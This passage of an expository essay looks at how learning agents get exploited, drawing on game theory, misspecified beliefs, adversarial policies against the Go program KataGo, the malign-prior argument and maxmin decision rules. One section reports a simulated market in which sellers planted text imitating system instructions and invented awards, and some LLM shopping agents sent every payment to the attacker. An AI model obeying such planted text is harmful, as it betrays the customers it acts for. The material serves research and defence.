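*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that an adviser can exploit a client by the same method. In each round the state of the world is A or B with equal probability. The adviser sees the state and says "red" or "green", and the client then chooses Left, Middle or Right. The client's payoffs are the same as Lena's, with A in place of Top and B in place of Bottom. The adviser's payoffs are the same as Oscar's, except that Middle gives the adviser 0. (The paper's payoff table gives the adviser −2 for Middle in state A, but the calculation in its proof requires 0.) An adviser who committed to a fixed rule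 for choosing the word could average at most 0.

Over 2,000 rounds, the adviser says "red" for A and "green" for B in the first half, then swaps them in the second. After "red", the client goes through roughly the same 1,000 rounds as Lena, which earns the adviser about 900. After "green", the client learns to choose Middle and keeps choosing it long after "green" has come to mean A. The adviser averages about 0.45 a round over all 2,000 rounds.

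### Finding the best way to exploit a learner

These schemes need only one switch, but the best scheme in a larger game can be very hard to find. Deng and colleagues describe finding it as a steering problem. The totals for the learner's actions mark a position, every move by the opponent shifts it, and the learner plays the action with the highest total. The opponent may have to lose money for a while to reach a position where the learner plays badly.

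*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). The proof uses games in which planning against the learner amounts to finding a short route through a list of cities. In some of these games, any efficient planner falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this result to a broad class of mean-based learners and showed that letting the opponent randomise doesn't make planning easier.

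These theorems should give learners little reassurance, because they are about the hardest games and the best plans, and an opponent can profit from a plan that is far from the best. Assos and colleagues list several settings where efficient methods exist, including auctions, contracts, persuasion, and games in which each side has two actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that when one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent gets close to the best total just by responding to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

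### Swap regret and calibrated forecasts

A learner is better defended if it meets a stricter standard, low swap regret. Swap regret is how much more the learner could have earned by replacing each action, every time it was played, with some other action. Lena has no ordinary regret after the 1,000 rounds, but her swap regret is 450, because she would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in every round where she played Right.

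Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret per round falls to zero, the opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. To see why, sort the rounds by what the learner did. Over all the rounds in which the learner played Right, the opponent chose Top and Bottom with certain frequencies. Low swap regret means that Right is close to the best response to those frequencies. The opponent could then have earned about as much by committing to them, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the rounds in which the learner played each other action. (Two-action learners are safe with low ordinary regret because the only real swap, exchanging the two actions, gains exactly as much as always playing the first plus always playing the second.)

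Lin and Chen show that this protects the client even if the adviser knows the client's learning rule. The adviser's average gain above the Stackelberg value is at most proportional to the client's swap regret per round.

The protection fails if the learner has private information, as the buyer does. Braverman and colleagues propose that the buyer also compare its bids at each value with its bids at lower values. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer ended with no gain. It would have kept $50 if it had bid as it did when the item was worth 25 cents and quit after auction 800. If a buyer avoids this kind of regret, the seller can earn no more than it would by charging the best fixed price.

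A learner can also achieve low swap regret by making calibrated forecasts and best responding to them, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Lena's forecasts in matching pennies weren't calibrated, even though she always gave heads a probability near 50 percent after the first few rounds and half of Oscar's coins were heads. Oscar never showed heads when she said exactly 50 percent and always did when she said slightly less, and that small difference determined what she played.

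According to Fikioris and colleagues, it is enough for the learner's forecasts to be right on average within each group of rounds where it chose the same action. The forecasts must be partly random, or the opponent could work out each one in advance. This method would work for Lena even if her prior about Oscar were wrong and she didn't suspect that he was reacting to her.

A learner that notices changes quickly can still be exploited. Fikioris and colleagues cite a game where each player has three actions and the learner's rule has low regret over every stretch of rounds. An opponent who switches at the right moments averages 1/2, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

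### Budgets and groups of learners

Advertisers usually have a budget, so what they spend today limits what they can spend later. Suppose an advertiser can afford 500 ads over 1,000 days, at most one a day. Each ad is worth $1 for the first 500 days, and after that either $2 or nothing. In hindsight, the best steady plan is to buy every other day if the value doubles, and every day until the money runs out if it falls to nothing. However many ads the advertiser buys in the first 500 days, it ends up at least $125 behind the best steady plan in one of the two cases. This gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, so no rule can guarantee low regret, let alone low swap regret.

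Fikioris and colleagues therefore set two more modest goals. The opponent should earn no more than a version of the Stackelberg value that accounts for budgets, and the learner should do nearly as well as its budget allows whenever the opponent keeps to a fixed random strategy for long enough. Their learner forecasts the opponent's play and best responds within its budget, but the usual kind of calibration no longer works.

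A budget often makes the best response a mixture, such as buying the expensive ad on 37 percent of days. The percentage can take any value, so checking forecasts separately for each response would require infinitely many groups. The researchers' "response calibration" checks the whole range of percentages together, which stops the opponent from exploiting the learner. But the learner might still do badly if it overestimates what an action costs and never finds out that it could afford it. A second check, "Lagrangian calibration", tests the cost forecasts and gives errors more weight when the budget is tight. With both checks in place, the opponent's total gain above the benchmark grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. For second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the same researchers had earlier found that a one-line rule that raises bids after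 underspending and lowers them after overspending is enough under a mild assumption.

Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider several learners facing one opponent, such as sellers whose pricing algorithms all deal with the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may still gain by changing strategy over time, because the sellers randomise independently. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers adopt them. However, the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, and the paper shows that, in general, no method can avoid a computation this hard.

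### Why experience may not correct the mistake

Some agents keep losing even though nobody is changing strategy to trick them. Their own choices determine what they observe, and what they observe seems to confirm what they believe. Esponda and Pouzo call this kind of stable situation a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and it holds whichever of the beliefs it considers possible are closest in relative entropy to what it sees when everyone behaves this way. They prove that if the agents' behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

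One of their examples is a consumer who thinks every unit has the same price when the price actually rises with use. Suppose an electricity company charges q²/2 dollars for q units, so each extra unit costs about q dollars. If an extra unit is worth 12 − q dollars to the consumer, the best choice is 6 units. But a consumer who looks only at the average price, q/2, will use 8 units, where the average price and the value of the last unit are both $4. The consumer then pays $32 instead of $18, which is $14 more for extra electricity worth only $10. The consumer sees no sign of the mistake, because every bill works out to the expected $4 a unit.

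This loss comes from the belief. A consumer with no theory of prices who tried different amounts and tracked which worked best would find the right one. So a simple no-regret rule can protect an agent in a stable environment, even though an opponent who plans ahead can exploit the same rule.

A wrong belief can also prevent an agent from settling on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist that can charge $2 or $10. On average it sells 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, so the low price brings in $68 and the high price $20. But the monopolist underestimates how sharply demand falls as the price rises. After a long time at $2, it calculates that it would sell 10 units at $10 and make $100, so it raises the price. If it stayed at $10 for long, it would learn from the poor sales and return to $2. In equilibrium it keeps charging $10 one time in 36, and each time it earns on average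 $48 less than it would at $2.

Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, study a worker who has wrong beliefs about what each action achieves and is paid by results. They prove that if the worker has two possible actions, the share of time spent on each converges under fairly general conditions. With three or more actions, the shares may never converge, even if the contract stays the same, and the worker can keep returning to actions it gave up long before. For the shares to keep changing, the worker must stick with some actions for longer and longer stretches.

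The worker is not always the one who loses. In another of their examples, hard work costs the worker $600 and produces $1,000 for the employer 86 percent of the time, while a lazy worker does so only 14 percent of the time. Suppose hard work also produces $2,000 one time in a thousand, and laziness never does. If the worker knows this, the employer can offer a $600,000 bonus paid only for the $2,000 result. On average, the bonus just covers the worker's cost of working hard, and the employer makes $262.

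Now suppose the worker wrongly thinks that a lazy worker has the same one-in-a-thousand chance. The bonus no longer gives any reason to work hard, so the employer has to pay $833 for each ordinary success instead. The employer's average profit falls to $145, and the worker ends up $117 better off than a worker with correct beliefs. Experience won't correct the mistake, because the worker always works hard under this contract and never sees what happens when a worker is lazy.

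## How deliberate attacks differ from wrong priors

A mistake about a situation harms an agent only if that situation arises, and an attacker can make it arise. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, had such a mistake for years. People had played against it and studied with it since 2019, but apparently nobody exploited the mistake until researchers trained other programs to beat it.

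### A Go program's blind spot

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program looks ahead before it moves. It usually plays better when it examines more positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position but couldn't see its internal workings. One attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early and won 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo didn't look ahead. When the researchers added a rule against ending games early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

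They then attacked the repaired program. The new attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. It also won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo without the added rule. In those games KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

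Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo only because they found positions that it misjudges. In the games it lost to the ring attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

A belief this wrong can have almost no effect on a program's average accuracy. Suppose a program is 99 percent sure of winning in positions where it loses 99 percent of the time, and that one ordinary game in 100,000 reaches such a position. The relative entropy in that position is about 4.5, or 0.000045 per game on average. The bettor who gave even odds on a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads had a relative entropy of 0.020 per toss, about 450 times as much. But an opponent who can bring about the bad position in every game raises the program's average to 4.5, more than 200 times the coin bettor's.

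### Repairs that did not last

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions like those in the ring attack. By the following May, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the updated version, with KataGo examining only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

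Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker for nine rounds, training a new attacker after each round. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the vulnerability. Newly trained attackers beat both defences.

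| Program | Positions it examined per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. A new attacker won 81 percent of games against the program that had been through nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The program also beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. It seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general, whereas a human novice who hears about the trick can easily avoid it.

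Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, if researchers can find a way to produce them with less computation.

KataGo has all the information it needs to judge a ring correctly. The rules and the position on the board determine who wins with best play, so a computer that could examine every continuation would never misjudge one. The coin bettor, by contrast, couldn't work out which way the coin was biased by calculation alone.

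### Shopping agents that take the first offer

An AI system can have both an ordinary bias and a weakness that only an attacker would use. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models shopped for customers and other language models sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

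Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it met all these requirements, and nothing otherwise. The researchers told each shopping agent to find the cheapest business that met them all.

*Magentic Marketplace* tested how often shopping agents accepted the first, second or third offer they received. In separate runs, the researchers added manipulative text to one business's description. Some of it used prompt injection, imitating system instructions that told agents to choose that business or avoid its competitors. The table combines results from the paper and Microsoft's summary of it.

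| Shopping agent | How often it took the first offer | Effect of planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Some, from the more aggressive version |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | All payments went to the attacker |
| GPT-4o | 100% | All payments went to the attacker |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | All payments went to the attacker |

The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases. Even so, they are too far above the 33 percent expected from random choice to be luck. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

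Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the planted instructions best but still accepted the first offer almost every time, so fixing one weakness doesn't necessarily fix the other.

The first-offer bias amounts to a belief that later offers won't be worth waiting for. Suppose three restaurants can each supply a meal worth $20 to the customer, at a price equally likely to be anything from $8 to $12. On average, the first offer costs $10 and the cheapest of the three costs $9, so an agent that never waits loses $1 per meal. This happens even if none of the restaurants knows about the bias. A restaurant that does know can answer first and charge $12, although the cheaper of the other two offers would average $9.33.

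The bias may also explain why the agents did worse when they had more choice. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results in the larger restaurant market from 3 to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. No business was trying to trick the agents. The researchers suspect that agents who contact more unsuitable businesses get more bad offers early on, and then accept one.

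Planted instructions cause harm only if someone writes them deliberately, since an honest restaurant would not write one by accident. The agent's mistake is treating a seller's text as an order from someone it should obey, not misjudging food or prices.

### Manipulators inside a prior

The most extreme proposed attack would come from inside the agent's own prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed what researchers now call the universal prior, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program K bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next observation, the agent keeps the programs whose output matches its observations so far and, for each possible next observation, adds up the weights of the programs that output it.

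No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but its support includes every pattern that a program can produce. If a 1,000-bit program generates the agent's observations, the ln(1/w) limit caps the agent's total log loss at about 693. Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the approach still fails to meet its own requirements for a universal predictor.

In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some of these programs could manipulate anyone who used the prior. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail:

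1. A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce complicated patterns, in as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough for a universe where intelligent beings evolve. The evolution might take an enormous number of steps, but the prior doesn't penalise programs for running slowly.
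2. Some of these beings might work out that a short program generates their universe, and that people in other universes use the prior to make decisions. If they want to influence those decisions, they can simulate the people and find out what they will observe.
3. The beings record those observations somewhere a simple program might read from, such as a particular cell in the grid. A program that simulates their universe and reads that cell will now predict the people's observations correctly.
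4. An honest program would simulate the people's own universe and read off what they see. But it needs a long description of where in that universe to look. The beings' program can leave much of this out, because the beings have already chosen whom to target.
5. The beings predict accurately until an important decision comes up, then make a false prediction that leads the people to do what they want.

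Xu guesses that the beings would care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand. By concentrating on these, they could make their predictions a billion to a trillion times more likely to match a particular target's observations. That would make up for 30 to 40 extra bits elsewhere in the program.

Suppose the beings' program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, so it has 1,024 times as much weight. More data won't change this ratio while both programs make the same predictions. When the beings lie, the agent gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,025. It loses about 6.9 in log score, well within the limit of 693, and then rejects their program. But the limit doesn't cover what the agent loses by acting on the false prediction, which could be everything it has.

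### Objections and a change of mind

One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then lies needs extra instructions for the lie, which would reduce its weight. Xu replies that it doesn't need them, because the beings decide to lie for their own reasons. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that the beings in one especially simple universe might have most of the influence.

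A more serious problem is that the beings can't see which part of their universe the program reads. In the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic imagines a machine with 80 instructions for its output, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Nothing inside the simulated universe reveals what each one does, so the beings face 3⁸⁰ possibilities. They are about as likely to guess the right one as to guess 127 coin tosses in a row.

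Christiano replies that the beings can signal in many ways at once and only have to do better than the honest program. Very few ways of reading a universe would pick out one particular camera on one planet, and more should pick out signals that an advanced civilisation has built for this purpose. This is the right comparison, but nobody can calculate what share of the readings would pick out either one, so Christiano seems too confident in the answer.

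nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that the beings live inside a program and so can't simulate someone who uses a prior that no program can calculate. They could try to target people who use an approximation, but then the argument would have to work for that approximation too. Xu accepts that the problem might not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to calculate.

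Cole Wyeth, who had rejected Christiano's argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, so it wouldn't count as an attack. But the prior doesn't include the assumption that the agent using it is part of the universe. Under the prior, the observations could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. It therefore gives a low probability to their coming from a decision-maker on an inhabited planet, and when they do, hypotheses that explain this become more likely, such as one in which beings target decision-makers. This update is a mistake, because the agent should have known from the start that it was running on a computer someone had built.

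Wyeth still doubts that the prior would be manipulated in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes, and might have to coordinate with others trying to do the same. A program would also have to be able to simulate our universe. As important moments passed without interference, the agent would come to consider manipulation less likely, though this could take many years.

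The argument depends on so many conditions that it gives little reason to expect such an attack. But it shows that an agent can be open to manipulation even when its prior includes the truth and has a strict limit on its log loss.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell an attack from an ordinary loss caused by wrong beliefs.

| Agent | Does it lose when nobody is trying to beat it? | Must an opponent search for the weakness? | Would its own records reveal it? | What would help? |
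|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor with the wrong odds on a coin | Yes, to anyone with better odds | No | Yes | Better beliefs |
| Shopping agent that takes the first offer | Yes | No | Yes, if it looks at later offers | Better beliefs about waiting |
| Shopping agent that obeys planted instructions | No | Only a little | Only after an attack | Separating customers' orders from sellers' text |
| KataGo | Very rarely | Yes, at great expense | Only after an attack | More computation and practice, up to a point |
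| User of the universal prior | No | Yes, at enormous expense | Not before the false prediction | A different prior |

The most useful test is whether the agent loses to people who pursue their own interests without studying it. The coin bettor would break even against strangers who picked sides at random, but loses to anyone with a better estimate of the coin's odds. KataGo beats its ordinary opponents, even though they also want to win.

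The effort needed to find an exploit is a less reliable sign of an attack. Wang and colleagues needed about 2,200 days of computing on a powerful graphics chip to train the ring attacker. But the planted instructions took only a few sentences, and similar text worked on several models.

Whether an agent can correct its mistake before it loses much depends on its records. The coin bettor can count heads, and a gym member can count visits. KataGo had played a huge number of games against itself, but these games did little to reveal its blind spot, because its opponent shared it. Its developers learned what to fix from the games it lost to an attacker.

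We can't distinguish attacks from wrong priors by what would fix them. More computation helps KataGo, but the universal prior already assumes unlimited computation and would still need changing.

### Where the distinction blurs

A weakness that is hard to find can be easy to use afterwards. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the ring attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several leading Go programs without having to search for the weakness, just as a gym does not have to search for optimistic customers.

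Others can also start to exploit an ordinary bias deliberately. A restaurant might answer quickly at first only because it has good software, then notice that customers' agents accept whatever it charges. If it raises its prices for that reason, it is exploiting the bias on purpose, even though the agents' beliefs haven't changed.

False evidence falls between deliberate attacks and wrong priors. In the Microsoft market, invented awards and customer reviews increased what GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid to dishonest businesses. Suppose half of all restaurants are good, and an agent has learned from honest ones that a good restaurant is eight times as likely as a bad one to mention an award. When the agent sees an award, it estimates an 89 percent chance that the restaurant is good. If every restaurant starts to claim an award, the correct estimate is 50 percent. The agent's likelihood is now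 wrong, but it was right until sellers learned to imitate the evidence.

The manipulated user of the universal prior is both under attack and mistaken. If Wyeth is right, the beings gain their influence because the prior leaves out something the agent knows, that it is a computer on an inhabited planet. A prior that already included this fact would remove much of the beings' advantage, even if they tried just as hard. Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument reaches the same conclusion without relying on the universal prior. If so, replacing that prior might not be enough to prevent the manipulation.

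Some remedies work only against an opponent who plans ahead. Xu suggests choosing the version of the universal prior at random, for example by basing it on precise historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The beings then couldn't tell which version to target. Random choice protects a player in matching pennies for the same reason. Randomizing wouldn't help the coin bettor, who would still have the wrong odds.

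Xu also considers penalising programs that take a long time to run, since the beings need time to evolve and to simulate other universes. This makes an attack harder, but it also makes the agent give less weight to the true explanation of its observations if that explanation takes a long time to run, as a full simulation of our universe would.

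## Decision rules that use many priors instead of one

An agent that distrusts its prior can replace it with a set of probability distributions, which economists call a credal set. Under the maxmin rule, the agent calculates each option's average payoff under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest average is highest.

### A coin with a range of odds

Suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.65. A one-dollar bet on heads at even money loses 10 cents on average if the chance is 0.45, and a bet on tails loses 30 cents on average if the chance is 0.65. Not betting loses nothing, so the agent refuses both bets. It will pay at most 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and it won't sell one for less than 65 cents.

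If the true chance of heads is 0.6, this agent loses nothing to the informed bettor who won 20 cents a toss from the agent that believed 0.5. But it also gives up the 20 cents per dollar it could have gained by betting on heads.

The rule protects the agent as long as its set of priors contains the true probabilities, because the average payoff under the true probabilities then can't be lower than the worst average over the set. If the agent starts with nothing at stake and accepts only bets whose worst average is at least zero, it can't lose on average. If the true chance is 0.7, which is outside the set, the protection fails, and an informed bettor can buy tickets from the agent at 65 cents and make an average of 5 cents on each.

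A wider range gives more protection but rules out more good bets:

| Chances of heads the agent considers | What it does when offered either side at even money | Average gain per dollar if the true chance is 0.6 | Largest average loss per heads ticket sold if the true chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | Bets on heads | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | Refuses both | 0 | 5 cents |
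| 0.45 to 0.75 | Refuses both | 0 | 0 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed the maxmin rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* to explain a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single prior explains this, because it would have to make both colours less than 50 percent likely in the second urn. But under the maxmin rule, someone who thinks the chance of black there is between 40 and 60 percent will value a $100 bet on either colour at $40, its lowest expected payoff across that range. The rule doesn't say how wide the range should be.

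Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people act as if they follow the rule whenever their preferences meet certain conditions. One is that splitting money between two equally attractive bets never makes a person worse off. Half a bet on black and half a bet on red pays $50 whatever happens, so this person prefers it to either bet alone. A person's preferences determine their credal set, but the theorem doesn't establish which sets are reasonable. Nehring (2016) complains that when economists infer beliefs from choices in this way, a person's dislike of ignorance tends to obscure the ignorance itself. For example, someone who refuses both sides of a bet may know very little or may just be cautious.

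### Overpaying for insurance

The maxmin rule can also cost an agent money when the true probability is in its set of priors, if the agent already faces a risk. Suppose a homeowner thinks the yearly chance of losing a $200,000 house to fire is between 1 and 5 percent. At 5 percent, the average loss without insurance is $10,000 a year, so a homeowner who follows the rule will pay up to that much for full cover. If the true chance is 1 percent, the average loss is $2,000, and an insurer who knows this can charge $10,000 and make $8,000 a year on average.

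*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares the maxmin rule with a stricter one, associated with the economist Truman Bewley, that ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good under every prior in the set. A homeowner who bought insurance only when the stricter rule ranked it above staying uninsured would pay at most $2,000. At a premium of $3,000, the rule ranks neither option above the other, so the homeowner needs another way to decide. Staying uninsured by default would avoid the insurer's trap, but would be a mistake if the true chance were 5 percent.

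### Refusing both sides with a single prior

Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that even an agent with one prior will often refuse both sides of a bet if the other person may know more.

In one of his examples, two people consider betting on whether a Republican will win the presidency. The first starts 75 percent confident that one will, and the second 25 percent. Each then sees some private evidence, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. At even money, the second person accepts only if their evidence points against the Republican. Such evidence is three times as likely if the Republican is going to lose. So if the first person's evidence is neutral, the second person's acceptance should reduce the first person's odds from 3:1 to 1:1. The first person will therefore pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Republican wins, which they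 would otherwise value at 75 cents. They also won't bet against the Republican with this opponent at any price.

A better price can even make a bet less attractive. In another of Morris's examples, one person starts out 83 percent confident that a ticket will pay $1, the other starts out 50 percent confident, and each sees a signal that is right two thirds of the time. After a bad signal, the more confident person buys the ticket at 70 cents but refuses it at 60. At 70 cents, the opponent would sell whatever signal they had seen. At 60 cents, the opponent would sell only if they had also seen a bad signal, and two bad signals make the ticket worth only about 56 cents to the more confident person.

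Morris admits that this doesn't explain Ellsberg's urns, because someone who can choose between all four bets learns nothing about the second urn from the offer. He suggests that people follow a habit that usually serves them well, since a person who asks for odds on both sides is often trying to exploit them. To distinguish this habit from a dislike of unknown odds, he proposes checking whether one assumption about what the other side knows can explain all of a person's refusals. If it can't, the person probably does dislike unknown odds.

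Morris's bettor can be less cautious against a machine that picks sides at random, whereas a maxmin agent still refuses both sides and gives up the gain. But the bettor's protection depends on a prior about who is well informed, which can be wrong, while the maxmin agent's protection doesn't depend on any beliefs about its opponent.

### News that makes a fair ticket look bad

Learning creates a more serious problem for the maxmin rule. Suppose an agent knows a coin is fair, so it values a $1 ticket on heads at 50 cents. Someone tosses the coin and draws a black or red ball, both out of the agent's sight. The agent thinks the chance of black is between 0.1 and 0.9. It then learns whether the results match (heads with black, or tails with red).

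If the chance of black is 0.1, a match makes heads only 10 percent likely, because the most likely match is tails with red. If the chance is 0.9, hearing that the results don't match also makes heads 10 percent likely. So if the agent updates every prior in its set by Bayes' rule, its range for heads becomes 0.1 to 0.9 after either announcement, and it now values the ticket at 10 cents. A bookmaker can sell it the ticket for 49 cents before the announcement and buy it back for 11 cents afterward, so the agent is certain to lose 38 cents.

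The maxmin agent's confidence falls whatever news it hears. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 39 cents not to hear the news. Bayes' rule protects an agent with a single prior from this loss.

*(Un-)Common Preferences, Ambiguity, and Coordination* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani, 2023) describes when maxmin agents avoid such reversals. An agent can avoid them by widening its initial set of priors until it includes every combination of the possible chances of each piece of news and the possible beliefs after hearing it. In this example, the agent would then value the ticket at 10 cents from the start, even though it knows that the coin is fair. It would avoid the certain loss, but it would almost never buy the ticket. Alternatively, the agent could decide in advance to keep the ticket whatever it heard, and stick to that plan. It loses nothing by doing so here, but an agent that never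 reconsiders can be exploited in the same ways as an updateless agent.

### A penalty for distance from a model

A credal set suits an agent that doesn't know which of several models is right. An agent may also doubt that any of them is, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats the two as separate worries. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for the second. The agent starts from a reference model q and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution p, but pays a penalty that grows with the relative entropy between them:

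value of an action = the minimum over p of [average payoff under p + D(p, q)/λ]

The number λ measures how much the agent doubts its model. When λ is near zero, the penalty is so large that the agent trusts the model completely, and when λ is very high, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome.

Suppose the reference model gives heads a chance of 0.55. Under that model, a one-dollar bet on heads at even money has an expected gain of 10 cents. If λ is 0.1, the imagined opponent does best by lowering the chance to 0.50. The bet then breaks even and the penalty adds 5 cents, so the agent values the bet at 5 cents. If λ is 0.2, the opponent lowers the chance to 0.45. The bet then loses 10 cents on average and the penalty adds 10, so the agent values the bet at zero and would refuse it if λ were any higher.

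Doubling the stake has the same effect on this decision as doubling λ, so with λ at 0.1, the agent accepts bets on heads up to about $2 and refuses larger ones at the same odds. A maxmin agent that accepts a bet will accept it at any size. The penalty therefore gives better protection against an adversary who multiplies the stakes, but it doesn't protect the agent from losing small bets over and over. If the true chance of heads is 0.4, the agent will keep betting a dollar on heads and losing an average of 20 cents per bet.

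The penalty can also target different mistakes. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) compares a penalty for changing the agent's overall forecast with one for changing only its prior.

### Doubt that depends on the record

In Hansen and Sargent's rule, λ is fixed. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it depend on how well the agent's models have explained the past. The agent has a prior over several models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It also compares its best model with the best fit that a much broader class of models could have achieved. For a coin, that class can include every possible bias, so the best fit is the observed frequency of heads. The agent then sets

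λ = (best model's shortfall in total log score) / (c × number of observations)

where c is a constant that determines how forgiving the agent is.

In Lanzani's example, a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4 possible. It can bet a dollar on either side at even money or stay out. An ordinary Bayesian settles on 0.4, which is closer to the truth in relative entropy, and loses an average of 20 cents a toss by betting on tails. An agent using Lanzani's rule also settles on 0.4, but it notices that this model keeps misfitting the data by about 0.081 per toss in relative entropy. If c is below 0.2, the agent doubts the model enough to stay out.

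Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below the highest it could guarantee whatever happened. If one of its models is correct or nearly correct, the agent also does almost as well as if it knew the truth. An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility lacks the first guarantee, and one that always uses the maxmin rule lacks the second.

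How cautious the agent becomes depends on how fast its doubt grows. If it divides the shortfall by the square root of the number of observations, even a small flaw in its best model eventually makes it as cautious as possible. If the divisor grows faster than the number of observations, the agent's doubt fades and it goes back to losing 20 cents a toss.

The guarantee is modest. In the coin example it amounts to zero, which the agent could get by never playing. The agent uses the frequency of heads to measure its doubt but not to choose its bets, so it never makes the 20 cents a toss that an agent with calibrated forecasts would make by betting on heads. The right c also varies from one decision problem to another. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes many problems where an agent sees only the results of its own choices. It also assumes that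 the environment doesn't change, so the guarantee doesn't hold against an opponent like Oscar, who behaved predictably until Lena trusted the pattern and then switched.

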